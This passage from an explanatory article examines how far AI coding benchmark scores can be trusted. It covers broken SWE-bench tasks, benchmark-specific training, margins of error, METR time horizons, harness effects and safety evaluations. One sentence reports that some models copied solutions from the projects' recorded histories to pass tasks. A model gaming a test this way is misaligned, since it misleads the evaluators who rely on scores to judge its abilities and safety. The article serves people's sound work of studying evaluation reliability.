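The flaws also cast doubt on the best scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, it would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of those passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

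Flaws like these can also distort comparisons between domains. Researchers were able to make the tests stricter for 82% of the Astropy tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 28% of the scikit-learn tasks. An agent could therefore appear better at astronomy software than at machine learning partly because the astronomy tests miss more mistakes.

### Training for one kind of task

A higher score can reflect skill at one type of task. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that other developers had trained further on records of agents fixing reported problems. This training had raised the models' SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points.

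The researchers then tested the models on LiveCodeBench's competition problems and on three other kinds of task from Django: writing a missing function from its description, finishing a half-written one and repairing a damaged one. In 18 of the 28 comparisons, the further training had made the model worse.

Skywork-SWE is a typical case. Training raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 7.0% to 38.0%. It also became better at writing Django functions (from 64.1% to 68.8%), but worse at finishing them (from 60.2% to 57.7%) and repairing them (from 47.4% to 41.8%). Only one of the seven models got better at repairing Django functions, even though they had learned to fix bugs in Django.

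These were small models working without tools, and two of them sometimes ignored the required answer format. Many of the changes are also small enough to be due to chance. Shibaev and colleagues accept that benchmarks can separate weak models from strong ones, but they object to using a single benchmark to choose between models with similar scores, which is when a buyer most needs help. For example, six agents with similar scores on SWE-bench Verified scored from 11% to nearly 100% in obscure programming languages.

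### How many tasks does each domain need?

Publishing a score for every domain would solve the problem of unknown weights, but most benchmarks are too small for that. If the tasks are a random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. Claude Opus 5 completely solved 47.9% of the 119 scientific repair tasks in SWE-bench Science, which gives a margin of 9 points. Its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 57%. For a single field with 24 tasks and about the same score, the margin is 20 points, so the range runs from 28% to 68%.

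*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives margins of error for several coding benchmarks, including 4.4 percentage points for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and 13.6 points for a benchmark with 48 tasks. Halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

Comparing two domains is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. With 24 tasks in each and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is 28 points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 190 tasks per domain. DomainCodeBench meets that standard, with 200 functions in each of 12 domains, but it did not run the code. Even if an agent were equally good in 20 domains, we would still expect about one of them to look unusually easy or hard by chance at this level of confidence.

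Running the same tasks again helps only a little in predicting performance on other tasks. *Robo-SWE* (2026) tested five combinations of model, harness and effort setting three times each on 236 tasks from robot software. Of these tasks, 83 were solved in all 15 runs and 81 in none. More runs would make the results on the other 72 steadier, but only new tasks would show whether the original 236 happened to be easy or hard.

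The formula is also valid only if the tasks represent the domain. All the astronomy tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Astropy, so even a thousand more from that project would mainly measure how well agents repair Astropy. A benchmark needs several projects in each domain, and its margin of error should reflect how much results vary between projects. Cuadron and Gupta account for this variation by repeatedly resampling whole projects instead of individual tasks.

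### Time horizons in different domains

METR, which ran the trials of developers, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, which makes different tasks easier to compare. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the agent has an even chance of completing. The time horizon indicates how difficult those tasks are, and the agent usually works much faster than the expert.

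METR has people attempt most of the tasks to find out how long they take. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the horizon. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR found an average β of about 0.6. At that value, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would have an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes.

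METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To see how other domains compare, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. For some of them, METR had only an overall score, so it assumed a value of 0.6 for β, which describes how sharply success rates fall as tasks get longer.

In 2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics competitions and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen or web pages, but were growing at a similar rate, so performance on these tasks lagged by only about two years. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which takes just over two years if the horizon doubles every four months. In self-driving, where the horizon doubled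 about every 20 months, the same gap would take 11 years to close.

Part of the gap in computer use may have come from poor tools. OSWorld, which introduced one of these benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent can know which button to press and still miss it, so these failures don't necessarily show a lack of subject knowledge. Poor tools may not explain the low scores on WebArena, however, where agents could read the structure of the page instead of relying on an image.

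The measure doesn't suit every domain, or even all programming. Price should roughly reflect the hours a programmer needs, but on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, higher-priced jobs were not clearly harder for a model, and METR could not explain why.

### What the horizon leaves uncertain

About nine months after the first time-horizon study, one of its main authors published a list of cautions on METR's website. The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The benchmark tasks are also self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a newcomer could finish in two hours, while someone who already knew the codebase might need much less time.

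METR has since expanded its suite, but the models have improved beyond what it can reliably measure. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could lengthen a model's measured horizon by commissioning training material similar to the test tasks. Descriptions of the tasks were public, and many involved cybersecurity contests or training machine-learning models. During 2025, the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks. By the sampling formula, 14 tasks leave a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

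AI companies have commercial reasons to improve at the skills the benchmark tests, so the horizon could rise faster than ability in other domains even if no developer intends to mislead, and the essay does not accuse any developer of that intent.

The essay also questions METR's choice of curve. That objection looks weaker, because a METR employee and another reader replied using different methods and found much the same trend over time. The employee attributed the trend to the range of task lengths and the steady rise in models' scores. The criticism of the sample still holds, and one of the study's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among its main weaknesses.

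### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

A benchmark can overstate how well an agent would do elsewhere if the benchmark's tasks are familiar, unusually clear or easy to grade automatically. METR expects benchmarks to be easier for models than real work in the same domain, partly because developers can train models on tasks that a computer can grade.

Passing the tests is only part of a programmer's job. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed agents' fixes that had passed the automated tests, and would have rejected many of them.

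Agents also do worse on a series of requests than tests of single requests suggest. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 requests from real Python projects, where each request built on the agent's earlier work. Agents completed 95% of individual requests, but everything worked at the end of a chain in only 51% of attempts. In 39% of attempts, the agent completed all 20 requests without a mistake along the way, close to the 36% calculated earlier for 20 features with a 95% chance each. When agents learned from an outside check that a request had failed and could try once more, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

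Scores can also be too low. DeepSeek reported 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified for its R1-0528 model with one harness, while Brand and Denain measured 33% with another. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores improved significantly when the organisation upgraded its harness, working environment and token limits in February 2026. Tests that reject correct solutions also lower scores. Even an accurate low score can soon be out of date, as when scores on scientific research tasks rose from 30% to 68% within weeks.

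These errors may not cancel out, and they can make domains look further apart than they are. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80% on web applications and 70% on chip design. If familiar tasks add 5 points to the first score and a harness without a circuit simulator takes 20 off the second, the benchmark will show 85% and 50%, a gap of 35 points instead of 10.

### Forecasts and tests for dangerous capabilities

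An average score isn't enough to forecast when AI could do a whole job, because it describes separate tasks and many projects need every part to work. If a project has one routine part and one specialised part, and success on each is independent, the agent from the first example finishes the project only 36% of the time (90% × 40%). Progress on the weakest part then matters most, and that may be a part no benchmark covers.

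Extending a trend adds further uncertainty. In its list of cautions, METR cites a model by the forecasting group AI Futures in which one assumption about how the difficulty of successive doublings changes can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Companies also use coding scores in safety decisions. OpenAI explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that a model's ability to complete software engineering tasks on its own was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI acknowledged that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

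For that purpose, a score that is too low is usually the more dangerous error. A developer might release a model because it failed a test that it would have passed with a better harness. A small sample can also give false reassurance. If an agent fails all 24 tasks in a test, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 12%. Someone who wants to misuse a model can also try repeatedly. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents completed 51% of chains per attempt, but 71% at least once in eight attempts.

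A score that is too high can also lead a company to delay a harmless model or focus its safety work on the wrong problem. Fixing code in Django is only indirect evidence of an ability such as breaking into a network, so a decision about that risk requires a test of that ability.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should first identify exactly what it tested. *Robo-SWE* names the model, the harness version and the effort setting, gives every attempt a one-hour limit, and separates service interruptions from the agent's failures. It reports how many tasks each combination solved in every run and how many in at least one. Epoch AI gives its test set-up a version number, lists the changes, and discloses that it uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because 16 don't run reliably on its systems.

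Readers also need to know how many tasks and projects each domain includes, what kind of work the tasks involve, and how the evaluators checked for faulty tests and for answers in the training data. Shibaev and colleagues recommend publishing results for each kind of task instead of a single score. They also ask developers who train a model for one kind of task to report whether it improved at others. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, which makes the answers less likely to appear in training data but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

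Evaluators also need to know why an agent failed. If it could not open a file or click a button, a better harness might raise its score in every domain, but better tools might not help if it used the wrong tax rate. Running at least two harnesses, including the strongest one available, would help to separate tool failures from mistakes about the domain.

When a benchmark reports results for each domain, readers can weight them to match their own work. Suppose an evaluation has 200 routine tasks, of which an agent solves 90%, and 50 specialised tasks, of which it solves 40%. The overall score is 80%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A company whose work is 70% specialised should expect about 55%. Its margin of error is about 10 points, because most of its estimate depends on the 50 specialised tasks.
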